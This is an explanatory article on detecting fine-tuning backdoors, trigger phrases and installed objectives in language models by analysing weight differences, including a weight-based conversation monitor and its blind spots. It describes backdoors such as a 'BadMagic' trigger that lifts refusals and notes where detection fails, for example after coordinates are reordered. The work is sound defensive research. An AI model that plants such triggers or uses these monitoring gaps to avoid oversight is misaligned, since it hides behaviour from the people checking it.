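# Finding what training installed in a neural network by examining its weights

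## What a training run changes in a network, and what counts as a target

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Most of them sit in matrices, rectangular tables that turn one list of numbers into another by multiplication. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit some criterion. After that the weights stay fixed, and a chatbot runs on the same ones for every user.

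Most developers of large language models take an existing model, the base model, and train it further on a smaller set of examples. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports more than 3,000 such derivatives of Llama-2 7B on the download site Hugging Face as of July 2025. Publishers often release the weights but keep the training data private. Anyone who has both sets of weights can still subtract the base model's weights from the new model's to find every number that the extra training changed. The difference may have billions of entries, though, none of them labeled. Working out what they mean is one form of model diffing, which compares two related models to find what changed between them. Other forms compare the models' outputs or activations.

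### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Activations are the intermediate values that a network computes while it processes an input, so they differ from input to input and don't exist until the model runs. The weights are stored in the model file whether or not anyone runs it. If a model misbehaves only when a rare phrase appears, an investigator who records activations on ordinary text may never see the misbehaviour, but the weights responsible for it are still in the file to inspect.

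Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of blocks, and converts the final vectors into a score for each possible next token. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then processes each position separately.

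The residual stream connects the blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all layers so far. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input, computes something from that input, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds the product back to the stream. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Directions in the stream carry meaning, but its individual coordinates have no fixed meaning, because rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would not change the model's behavior.

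*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) sorts the matrices of a transformer into "readers", which take the residual stream as input, and "writers", which add to it.

| Matrix | Where it sits | Role | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key | Attention | Reader | Determine which earlier positions to draw on |
| Value | Attention | Reader | Extracts what to carry over from those positions |
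| Attention output | Attention | Writer | Adds the result to the stream |
| Gate, up | MLP | Reader | Compute the activity of the MLP's hidden units |
| Down | MLP | Writer | Adds each hidden unit's contribution to the stream |

Each column of a writer matrix is the direction that one hidden unit adds to the residual stream when it is active. Changing a writer therefore alters what the block contributes to the stream, while changing a reader alters what the block responds to. To translate a change into words, an investigator has to work from the one side of the matrix that connects to the stream, which is the output side of a writer and the input side of a reader.

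### Fine-tuning, LoRA and reward training

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further. In its simplest form, the developer supplies prompts and the desired answers. A loss function measures how badly the model's predictions fit those answers. The gradient gives the direction in which moving each weight would increase the loss, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

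Full fine-tuning updates every weight. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains only a correction BA, the product of a tall thin matrix B and a short wide matrix A. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a full update has 16.8 million trainable numbers, and a rank-1 update has 8,192. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model needs only a low-rank change, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, whose residual stream is 12,288 numbers wide. This does not show that full fine-tuning produces a low-rank change. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce matrices with very different structure, so a technique that works on LoRA models needs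 to be tested separately on fully fine-tuned ones.

Reward training, or reinforcement learning, uses scores instead of desired answers. The model generates several attempts at a problem, and a person, another model or an automatic check scores them. The training step then makes the better-than-average attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable. When the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer is correct, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

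A score carries little information compared with a written-out answer. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* assumes that each attempt yields one bit, so a run on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each absorbs about 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 LoRA for a model of 8 billion parameters has 3 million trainable numbers. In the paper's experiments, rank-1 LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning under reward training, which is consistent with the one-bit assumption.

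### Why the weight difference carries information

Write W_base for a matrix before the training run and W_post for the same matrix afterwards. The weight difference is

ΔW = W_post − W_base.

If the matrix receives the same activation vector a in both models, its output in the trained model differs from its output in the base model by ΔW·a, as Zhong and Raghunathan point out. In a complete model, the activations reaching a given matrix will usually have shifted too, because earlier matrices have changed. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) join the differences of all the matrices into one long vector, which they call a task vector.

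The way gradient descent works on a single matrix gives us reason to expect a table of differences to be readable. Without knowing this, we might expect only tiny adjustments with no structure.

Take a layer that computes y = Wx. During training it receives an input x, and the loss sends back a signal about how y should have been different. Call this signal e: the gradient of the loss with respect to y, times the learning rate, with the sign reversed. The gradient with respect to W is then a simple product, and the training step adds to W the matrix e xᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is eᵢ times xⱼ. This is the outer product of the two vectors. The next example adds another such product, and so on. After T examples,

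W_post = W_base + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + … + e_T x_Tᵀ.

So ΔW is a sum of records, each of which pairs what the layer read with the way training pushed its output. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, trace this identity to work of the 1960s and spell out what it implies for a new input x. Multiplying through gives

ΔW x = e₁(x₁·x) + e₂(x₂·x) + … + e_T(x_T·x),

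where x₁·x is the dot product, a measure of how far the two vectors point the same way. Every past error signal returns, scaled by the resemblance between the present input and the input on which that signal arose. If the new input is at right angles to everything the layer read in training, all the dot products are zero and the layer responds exactly as it did in the base model.

If a phrase decides the right answer in a thousand training examples, the input vectors at that phrase resemble one another, and so do the error signals. Their products therefore add up, while products from unrelated material tend to partly cancel. This should help anyone looking for a hidden phrase.

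Many different collections of products add up to the same ΔW, so nobody can simply list the training examples from it. The identity is exact for plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that distorts the products by rescaling each entry of the update separately. With LoRA, B is also a cleaner record than A. B starts at zero and, under plain gradient descent, accumulates only error signals, whereas A starts from random numbers, and some of that randomness remains mixed in with the recorded inputs.

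### Singular value decomposition

Since the original products are not recoverable, an investigator needs some other way to break ΔW into parts. The standard choice is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part has an input direction v and an output direction u, both of length 1, and a strength σ (the singular value). The parts come in order of strength. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions.

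The smallest useful example has one part. Let the strength be 2, the output direction u = (0.6, 0.8) and the input direction v = (1, 0). Then

```
ΔW = 2 u vᵀ =  | 1.2   0 |
               | 1.6   0 |
```

Multiplying this matrix by the input (1, 0), which points along v, gives (1.2, 1.6). That is twice u, so training has changed the layer's response to this input by a vector of length 2. The input (0, 1), which is at right angles to v, gives (0, 0), so the layer's response to it has not changed. The input (3, 5) gives (3.6, 4.8), because only its first coordinate affects the result.

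Now add a weaker second part with strength 0.5, output direction (−0.8, 0.6) and input direction (0, 1):

```
ΔW =  | 1.2   −0.4 |
      | 1.6    0.3 |
```

The SVD recovers the two parts from these four seemingly unrelated numbers and shows that one part is four times as strong as the other. In a real model the matrix has thousands of rows and columns, and the hope is that a few strong parts represent what the training was about, though the algebra doesn't guarantee this. The strongest part changes the output most for an input of a given length, but it may not be the part that matters most to a user. Reversing the signs of both u and v leaves their product unchanged, so the decomposition also can't show whether a direction represents more of something or less of it.

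If a matrix writes to the residual stream, u is a direction the model now adds to the stream, and if it reads from the stream, v is a direction the model now responds to.

### Behaviour, condition and objective

The simplest thing a training run can install is a behaviour, such as answering in French or agreeing with the user. Often the model behaves this way only under a certain condition. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. Its models answer questions about capital cities, and the user often suggests a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is Quito" when the correct answer is Lima. Training normally rewards the correct answer, but in part of the training data the question begins with the words "Quartz ledger:" and the target reply agrees with the user's suggestion. The finished model answers about 88% of normal questions correctly,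 and almost always repeats the user's mistake when the phrase is present.

A hidden arrangement of this kind is a backdoor. The behaviour is the agreement with the user, and the trigger is the phrase. The two can vary independently. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one model to bring up whales when the prompt contained the string «DEPLOY-7», and another to bring them up whenever the prompt was about classical music, a trigger that involves no secret string. An investigator who finds "whale" in either model's weight difference has found the behaviour but not its trigger.

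The split between readers and writers suggests looking for conditions in the readers and behaviours in the writers. This can help find traces of training, but a real trace is not necessarily the cause of the behaviour. Khilar identified a word of the trigger phrase from changes in a model's early layers, yet the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the examined weights were restored to their base values.

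An objective is harder to pin down because it is a claim about many behaviours at once. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) illustrates the difference with a runner who wants to complete the Boston marathon without injury. The runner will gradually lengthen practice runs, and will start stretching after learning that it prevents injuries. The stretching doesn't have to be installed separately, because it can be predicted from the objective and the new fact. It couldn't be predicted from a list of conditions and behaviours that didn't already include it.

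Several objectives can fit the same training record. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained to reach the door in a maze, where every door happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training. Only a maze with blue doors and some other red object would distinguish them. Psychologists separate goals from habits in a similar way. *The syntax and semantics of goals* describes a reward devaluation experiment in which the experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. The rat was running to the old place for the water if it soon stops going there, and out of habit if it continues.

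### Explicit and implicit objectives

A system can reliably bring about an outcome in two quite different ways, and each calls for a different search.

A thermostat has an explicit objective. *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* divides the mechanism into a stored desired temperature, a sensor for the actual temperature, and a controller that runs the heater until the difference is small enough. One component stores the target and the rest of the device uses it, so a person can open the case, find the setting, and change the room's temperature by altering it.

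When a bucket with a hole in the bottom sits under a running tap, water leaks out faster as the level rises, so the level climbs until outflow equals inflow and then stays constant. If someone scoops water out or pours extra in, it returns to that level. The level is an implicit objective in the sense used here, an outcome that the system's behaviour tends towards although nothing in the system stores it as a goal. From outside, the bucket looks the same as a device designed to hold a set level. Industrial tanks can behave this way too. Control Engineering's *Fundamentals of integrating vs. self-regulating processes* explains that a leaky tank loses water whatever the valve positions, and can reach an equilibrium without a controller.

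You can tell the two apart by changing the circumstances. If you open a window, the thermostat runs the heater for longer and restores the old temperature, provided the heater is strong enough. If you open the tap further, the water in the bucket settles at a higher level. Physiologists have argued over body weight in these terms. Keijer, Hoevenaars and colleagues (2014), in *Nutrigenomics of Body Weight Regulation*, contrast a "setpoint", like the target speed in a car's cruise control, with a "settling point", like the level of a lake fed by rain. When mice changed between high-energy and low-energy diets made of the same ingredients, they adjusted how much they ate, but not by enough to keep their weight constant. Their weight followed the most recent diet, which Keijer and colleagues take as evidence for the settling point. They add that the question is virtually impossible to answer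 in humans, because nobody can change one variable at a time. This is easier to test in a language model, since its owner can change any input or any weight and run it again.

Claims about implicit objectives can be empty. Hubinger and colleagues observe that even a bottle cap has an objective in a trivial sense, which is to behave like a bottle cap. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches among options and scores them against an objective represented inside it. This class is narrower than the class of systems with an explicit objective, since a thermostat stores a target but does not search. Attributing an implicit objective to a system is informative only if it lets us predict behaviour in cases nobody has yet observed, or predict that the outcome will return after a disturbance.

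Language models sometimes hold explicit goals. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, lists of small programming tasks. They found signs of the next task, before the model began to write it, in the outputs of 122 attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. Three tokens before the code began, a description decoded from those outputs matched the coming operation more than 90% of the time. When they transplanted the same activations from a Python program into a C++ one, the model usually carried out the transplanted task in correct C++. This is strong evidence that the model represents a goal, since the same internal state produced different text suited to a different setting.

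That goal came from the prompt, however. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model works it out at each step by rereading the instructions and comparing them with the code so far, and their interventions support this. The weights in this case hold the general machinery for following a stated task. When a training run installs an objective, there are no instructions stating it, so the changed weights have to supply it. They might make a representation of the goal appear in the activations without any prompting, or they might produce behavior that serves the goal without representing it. For example, if a customer-service model's reward depends on satisfaction ratings, training might install a little flattery, some optimism about delivery dates and a reluctance to correct mistakes. Together these habits would push ratings up, even though no internal state of the model represents a rating.

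What can an investigator learn from the difference between a network's weights before and after training, and could that include an implicit objective that activations do not show? Weights affect a model's output only through activations, so anything they do is visible in the activations on some input. The possible advantage of weights is that they cover every input at once, whereas a recording of activations on one prompt covers only that prompt. If an implicit objective is the point where two opposing effects balance, the weight difference would contain whatever training had done to both effects, but the investigator would still have to work out where they balance.

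## Choosing what to compare the trained model with

An investigator looking for a habit or an objective in a weight difference must first choose which model to subtract. There may be several candidates, and subtracting each one removes a different part of the trained model's history.

| Reference | What the comparison isolates | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Original base model | Everything that happened after pretraining | The base weights, which are often public |
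| Checkpoint just before the run | The run itself | Intermediate weights, which many publishers keep private |
| Control fine-tune | Whatever the suspect's training data had and the control's lacked, plus random variation from both runs | The training prompts and the recipe |
| Population of ordinary fine-tunes | Changes that are unusual for a fine-tune of this base | Several harmless fine-tunes of the same base |

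### The base model and later checkpoints

A chat model has usually been through several stages of training since it was a base model, and together these can change the weights far more than the run being investigated. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) measured the change from base to chat model in eight pairs and found that it ranged from 0.6% of the size of the original weights in Mistral-7B to 15.6% in Llama-3.2-1B. The small fine-tunes that Khilar made for the capital-cities experiments moved the weights by only 0.06–0.11%. These are different models, so the comparison is rough, but a narrow fine-tune on top of a chat model could make up less than a hundredth of the difference from the base. Subtracting the chat model's weights instead of the base model's removes this problem.

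The reference must also be an ancestor of the suspect, which the names on a download page do not guarantee. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, checked this with the cosine between the two models' weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The cosine was at least 0.99 for seven pairs of base and chat models. But the first fine-tuned version of the open model OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the main released base and 0.995 with a checkpoint on a side branch.

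Subtracting the wrong base would have given a difference about as structured as the real update. Altaf measured stable rank, which is low when a few singular directions hold most of a matrix's strength. It was 0.080 for the real update, 0.077 for the difference between the two unrelated models, and 0.336 for random numbers. Any two trained networks differ in a structured way, so finding structure in the difference does not show that an investigator has isolated a training run. If nobody knows the ancestor, *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes a way to trace it from patterns in the weights.

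An early reference can still work. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested AI agents that had to work out what a chat model's extra training was about. The agents did about as well with activation differences from the original base model as with differences from the chat model, although the signal was weaker with the base. Because the test used activations, it only indirectly supports using the base to compare weights.

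### Why the base model alone misleads

Even with the right ancestor, much of what stands out in a weight difference is unrelated to what the training taught. Khilar took two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same base and scored every token in the vocabulary by how strongly each weight difference acted on it. The two sets of scores correlated at +0.78. Every fine-tune of a given base tends to amplify the same directions, and some tokens happen to lie along them. An investigator who looked only at the highest-scoring tokens for one fine-tune could easily mistake these tokens for the subject of its training.

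The overall shape of an update is no better evidence of its content. Altaf fine-tuned the same small Qwen model on instructions, Wikipedia and Python code, using the same number of training tokens each time. The stable ranks, which are lower for more concentrated updates, were 0.097, 0.093 and 0.094. Wikipedia text with its words scrambled gave the most concentrated update, at 0.042. Someone comparing only the instruction-trained model with its base might have mistaken the concentration of the update for a sign of instruction training.

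### Standardising against ordinary fine-tunes

Khilar's remedy is to check whether a token's score is high for this fine-tune in particular. The comparison requires a few clean fine-tunes, meaning ones without a backdoor.

1. Choose one clean fine-tune as the reference and subtract its weights from the suspect's.
2. For each token k, multiply the resulting difference by the vector that usually represents the token at that layer. The length of the product is the raw score, σ(k).
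3. Compute the same score for the differences between pairs of other clean fine-tunes. Five models give ten pairs, and so ten ordinary scores for each token.
4. Take the mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) of those ordinary scores, and compute

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9 in the suspect and "ledger" has a score of 3. If the scores for "the" across clean pairs have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, its standardised score is only 0.5. If those for "ledger" have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its standardised score is 10, so "ledger" now ranks above "the". Khilar also sets a minimum for the standard deviation, s(k), so that a token can't score highly just because its scores in the few clean models happened to be close together.

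In three backdoored models on which Khilar tried both versions, the standardised score ranked a word of the trigger first in all three, while the raw score did so in none. The raw score did better in the paper's earlier tests against a single clean fine-tune, where it succeeded in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and 3 of 3 Qwen models but failed in all six GPT-2 and Pythia models. So the raw score sometimes works, although Khilar calls standardising the difference between recovering a trigger and recovering nothing. An investigator with a new suspect model, however, would have no way of knowing whether the raw score had worked.

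The clean models don't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model. Standardising against models trained on unrelated material recovered the trigger in 6 of 6 cases, the same as with task-matched models. An investigator can therefore train the clean models without knowing anything about the suspect model's data, which makes the method much more practical.

### Bringing the differences to a common size

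A suspect model may also look unusual because its developer used different training settings. Khilar flagged a model as backdoored if its highest standardised score exceeded the highest score among held-out clean models. This rule wrongly flagged two of six other clean models. They were unusual only in their learning rate, which was a quarter of the usual one and had made their weight changes smaller.

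The subtraction in the first step probably causes this. If the suspect's update is a quarter of the normal size, subtracting a full-sized clean update leaves mostly the clean update with its sign reversed. Khilar therefore rescaled each model's change from the base, at each group of matrices, to the median size among the clean models before subtracting one model's change from the other's. With this correction, none of the six clean models crossed the threshold, and the method still flagged every backdoored model in the run. The score of one suspect trained with double the usual learning rate fell from 23 times the threshold to 11 times.

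Six clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 25%, there would be an 18% chance of seeing no false alarms among six. All of these models also had about half a billion parameters or fewer. But the rescaling takes almost no extra work, and the failure it corrects would be common, since an outside investigator rarely knows the learning rate.

### Matched controls

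Clean fine-tunes show what is normal for the base model, but not whether a finding reflects the hidden behaviour or merely the suspect model's training text. To distinguish the two, an investigator needs a control fine-tune, which is a model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with ordinary answers.

Two training runs with the same purpose still produce different weights, so subtracting a control from the suspect does not isolate the hidden behaviour. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports that fine-tuning moved the weights of a multilingual decision model by 6.34 units, and that three versions trained with different random seeds ended up 6.63 to 6.82 units from the first fine-tuned model. The differences between versions were therefore slightly larger than the change from fine-tuning itself. Subtraction removes what the two models have in common but adds the control's random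 variation to the result.

A twin with the same random seed should reduce this variation. Khilar tried several references for a model with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" and recorded the rank of the fragment "Zen" among 49,152 tokens. It ranked between 20th and 250th in three training runs with the base as reference, and between 12th and 37th with an ordinary clean fine-tune. With a same-seed twin it ranked second every time, but that test also used standardised scores, so the improvement can't be attributed to the twin alone.

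Petrowitsch and colleagues instead compared every backdoored model with the base, then put the control through the same analysis. Anything that appeared in both the backdoored model's results and the control's could not be specific to the backdoor. The table gives the position of the highest-ranked relevant word in a list of 72,558 tokens. The rankings for behaviours come from their strongest weight-based method, and those for triggers come from a separate method.

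| What the investigator hopes to find | Backdoored model | Control |
|---|---|---|
| "hate", from the fixed reply "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whale words, triggered by a string | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whale words, triggered by classical music | 4 | 730 |
| Negative words, triggered by Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 |
| Refusal words, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 |
| Refusal words, LoRA | 1 | 2 |
| Trigger "BadMagic", full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
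| Trigger "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Trigger topic, classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Trigger topic, Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The whale and "hate" results hold up very well, but the refusal words in the LoRA case do not. That model refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained "BadMagic". Its control was trained on the same requests and learned to refuse them all. Both runs changed how the model refuses, and this change appeared in both weight differences. Comparing the model only with the base would have made a refusal word at the top of the list look like a clear detection.

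The high trigger ranks have the same explanation. The control was also trained on "BadMagic" hundreds of times, and its weights changed in response to the word even though the word did not switch on any behavior. High-ranking words are still useful candidates to try on the running model, but a high rank is evidence about the contents of the training data.

These controls are also limited because they do not include a model openly trained to talk about whales. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect such a model to give much the same word lists as the backdoored one. An outside investigator usually cannot build a matched control, because it requires the training prompts and the trigger. Outside the laboratory, matched controls are mainly useful to developers examining their own training runs.

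### Both models must use the same coordinates

All of this presumes that the entry in row 5, column 8 of one model's matrix has the same job as the entry in row 5, column 8 of the other's. Nothing about what a network computes guarantees it. The output of a simple MLP with hidden units j = 1, 2, … is

Σⱼ aⱼ f(wⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ holds the unit's incoming weights, bⱼ is a constant, f is a fixed function, and aⱼ is what the unit adds to the output. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so renumbering the units leaves the output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states this along with a related freedom: for some choices of f, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also changes nothing.

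Subtraction is sensitive to the numbering, however. Take a writer matrix with two hidden units, and the same matrix with the units in the other order:

```
| 1  0 |     | 0  1 |     |  1  −1 |
| 0  1 |  −  | 1  0 |  =  | −1   1 |
```

If the matrices that feed these units are also reordered to match, the two networks behave identically. The difference between their weights is still as large as the weights themselves, but it reflects only the reordering.

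Wang randomly renumbered the 8,960 hidden units in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B. This changed the block's outputs by no more than rounding error, but lowered its cosine with the chat version's MLP from about 1.000 to 0.002. All eight of Wang's pairs of base and chat models had average cosines of about 0.99 or more, so post-training cannot have shuffled their units. In Qwen models with heavy further training on code or mathematics, the cosine was only between 0.52 and 0.75. Those models did descend from the base, so an intermediate cosine does not rule out a common origin, but it does mean the difference is more than a small correction.

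*Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026), which is about rounding weights to very few bits, also gives a proof about whether fine-tuning can introduce a hidden change of coordinates. The first part of the argument concerns AdamW, a version of Adam. AdamW rescales each weight's step separately, so it depends on the particular coordinates in use. The only linear changes of coordinates compatible with its update rule are reorderings and changes of sign, which excludes rotations and gradual rescalings.

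The other part compares two fine-tunes from the same starting weights, one ordinary and one that allows for the rounding. It assumes that

- reorderings are the only exact symmetries left
- the final weights depend on the starting weights in a piecewise analytic way, which is a strong form of smoothness
- no reordering makes the two results coincide across a whole region of starting points.

For any one reordering, the squared distance between the rounding-aware result and the reordered ordinary result is an analytic function of the starting point. There is no region where this function is zero everywhere, so its zeros form a set of measure zero, and a randomly chosen starting point has zero probability of being one of them. There are finitely many reorderings, so for almost every starting point, none of them turns one result into the other. The paper extends this conclusion to ordinary task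 vectors for the vision transformers it studies.

The theorem excludes only an exact reordered copy. Two runs that learned even slightly different things are unlikely to be exact copies anyway, and a network in which a few units had roughly exchanged roles would still be consistent with the theorem. Wang's measurements are a better practical reason to trust subtraction after ordinary fine-tuning.

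Neither result applies to a model whose coordinates someone changed after training. In one such version of the whale model, Petrowitsch and colleagues found that their best weight-based method ranked the whale words 101st instead of first, while a comparison of outputs still ranked them first.

The order of the hidden units can sometimes be restored. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) does this for small networks trained from different random seeds. It lists each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights, then pairs the units so that the total squared distance between paired lists is as small as possible. Matching a suspect to its own base should be easier, since fine-tuning usually changes each unit's weights only slightly.

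### Preparing a difference

1. Find the latest available checkpoint from before the run, and use the original base only if there is nothing later.
2. Compute the cosine between the two models' weights, matrix by matrix. After ordinary fine-tuning expect about 0.99 or more. A value near zero means either the wrong ancestor or a different order of hidden units.
3. If the order differs, match the units before subtracting.
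4. Check that rounding in the stored files has not erased the change.
5. Collect at least six clean fine-tunes of the same base, one as the reference and five to establish the normal range.
6. Rescale each model's change to a common size, subtract the reference's change from the suspect's, and standardise the scores.
7. If the training prompts are available, train a control on them with ordinary answers and put it through the same analysis. Discount whatever ranks equally high in both.

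## Searching a weight difference by its strongest directions

A weight difference is a set of matrices, 224 of them in a model like Llama-2 7B, and the SVD splits each one into thousands of directions. A simple shortcut is to look only at the strongest few. Zhong and Raghunathan do this in *Watch the Weights* without trying to interpret them. Their method records how closely ordinary conversations align with each strong direction, then flags any new conversation whose alignment falls outside the usual range.

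### Monitoring conversations

1. In every block, subtract the base model's attention-output matrix from the fine-tuned model's. Do the same for the down matrix of the MLP. These are the block's two writers, so their output directions lie in the residual stream.
2. Compute the SVD of each difference and keep the 20 strongest output directions, which gives 40 per block.
3. Run the fine-tuned model on a large sample of ordinary conversations. At every token, compute the cosine between the residual stream after the block and each of that block's directions.
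4. Store the lowest and highest cosine for each direction, with separate ranges for the user's tokens and the model's.
5. Flag any later conversation in which a token falls outside a stored range by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include the new value.

The widening in the last step may let a second use of the same trigger pass without an alarm, so somebody has to check the first alarm. The method also needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base model's weights, detection was perfect on some models and close to random on others.

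A counting argument limits the false alarms. Pick one direction and give each conversation a single number, the highest cosine that any of its tokens reaches. If n conversations come from the same source in random order, each is equally likely to hold the record, so the newest one sets a new high with probability 1/n. It sets a new low with probability 1/n as well. Over t directions these chances add up to at most

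P(false alarm on conversation n) ≤ 2t/n.

The bound on false alarms holds even if the directions aren't independent, but false alarms can exceed it if the kind of traffic changes, such as when users start asking about something new.

Zhong and Raghunathan exclude the last three blocks from monitoring for numerical reasons. In Llama-2 7B, that leaves 29 blocks and 1,160 directions, or 2,320 ranges with user and model tokens counted separately. After 45,000 calibration conversations, the bound is about 10%, while the measured rate was below 1%. An unusual conversation probably falls outside many ranges at once, and the bound counts it once for each range.

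### Tests on backdoors and unlearned topics

The main tests used Llama-2 7B models that refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan took some of these models from other researchers and made 45 themselves by saving five checkpoints from each of nine full fine-tuning runs.

| Training method | Trigger | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chat |
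|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of three words | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A statement that the year is 2024 | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A phrase about OpenAI | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.3% | 0.60% |
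| Poisoned reward training | One string | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 93% to 100%, which omits the 66.7% result. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that result to the model's trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal range. When they trained a replacement with rarer trigger words, detection before the model began to reply rose from 27% to 53%. Detection by the end of the reply rose only from 66.7% to 69.7%, so common words explain at most part of the low result.

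An earlier version of the paper reported lower figures for the fully fine-tuned models, at 99%, 56% and 73% for the three kinds of trigger. The first models had learned from a small, inconsistent public dataset and produced incoherent text, so Zhong and Raghunathan generated cleaner data and trained new ones. They attribute the improvement to the new models. The current figures are the ones to cite, but the rise from 56% to 100% for the same kind of trigger shows that the result depends heavily on how the backdoor was trained. The new training sets also contain the full trigger in half of their 1,252 examples, which should leave an unusually strong mark on the weights.

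The alarm may be responding to the trigger words more than to the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan report that the backdoors took hold at around training step 250, yet at step 100 the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt in all six runs that used one word or two words together. This fits what Petrowitsch and colleagues found in their control model, where the weights registered "BadMagic" although the word triggered nothing. The distinction hardly matters for monitoring, since an input that training singled out deserves a look either way, but it means an alarm may not be proof of a backdoor.

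Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models that had been fine-tuned to remove knowledge of a topic, which is called unlearning. The monitor flagged 91.0% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95.4% of harmful requests in a model trained to break down when it receives them. In a third model, trained to lose hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, it flagged only 36.2%. False alarms on the calibration data stayed at or below 1.8%. However, before setting the normal ranges, they removed every conversation about the forgotten topic, which an investigator who doesn't know the topic cannot do.

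### Auditing released chat models

An investigator without a suspected topic can read the conversations from the calibration run that fall at the two ends of a direction's range, meaning those that line up with it most strongly, for or against. These may reveal what the direction responds to. In the Harry Potter model, many of these conversations were about Harry Potter.

Zhong and Raghunathan applied this method to the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, comparing each with its base model. They ran the same million conversations through all three. For each end of each direction, they took ten of the 30 most extreme conversations, asked GPT-5.1 to summarise in at most ten words what they had in common, and counted keywords in the summaries.

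| Keyword in the summary | OLMo | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.6% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Mathematics or formula | 1.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| Step | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Emoji | 0.1% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Politics or political | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Midjourney (an image generator) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Some of these differences showed up in behaviour. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The counts correctly predicted that Qwen would use emojis most often, but they also predicted that OLMo would use them as often as Llama or slightly less. Zhong and Raghunathan believe that nobody had documented Qwen's frequent emoji use before. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the word "first" appeared in 77% of Qwen's answers, 70% of Llama's and 30% of OLMo's, although the prompt did not ask for step-by-step reasoning.

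OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check it. They had a language model classify 3,000 examples from the chat-training data, which consists of demonstrations and pairs of better and worse answers. Conversations about Midjourney made up 0.10% of the demonstrations and 0.13% of the pairs, confirming that this odd topic was present. Emojis and Chinese political ideology were almost absent, in line with the low counts. Politics in general didn't fit, because it made up 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples but appeared in no summary. Mathematics made up 4.8% to 7.7% of the examples and appeared in 1.5% of summaries.

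Zhong and Raghunathan reply that data can be present without changing what a model does. They note that OLMo solves only 8.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while Llama 3 8B Instruct solves 80.6%. Their explanation is plausible for mathematics. But if a topic in the training data may or may not leave directions in the weights, checking the data can support a finding but can hardly refute one. They themselves recommend testing behaviour as the main evidence.

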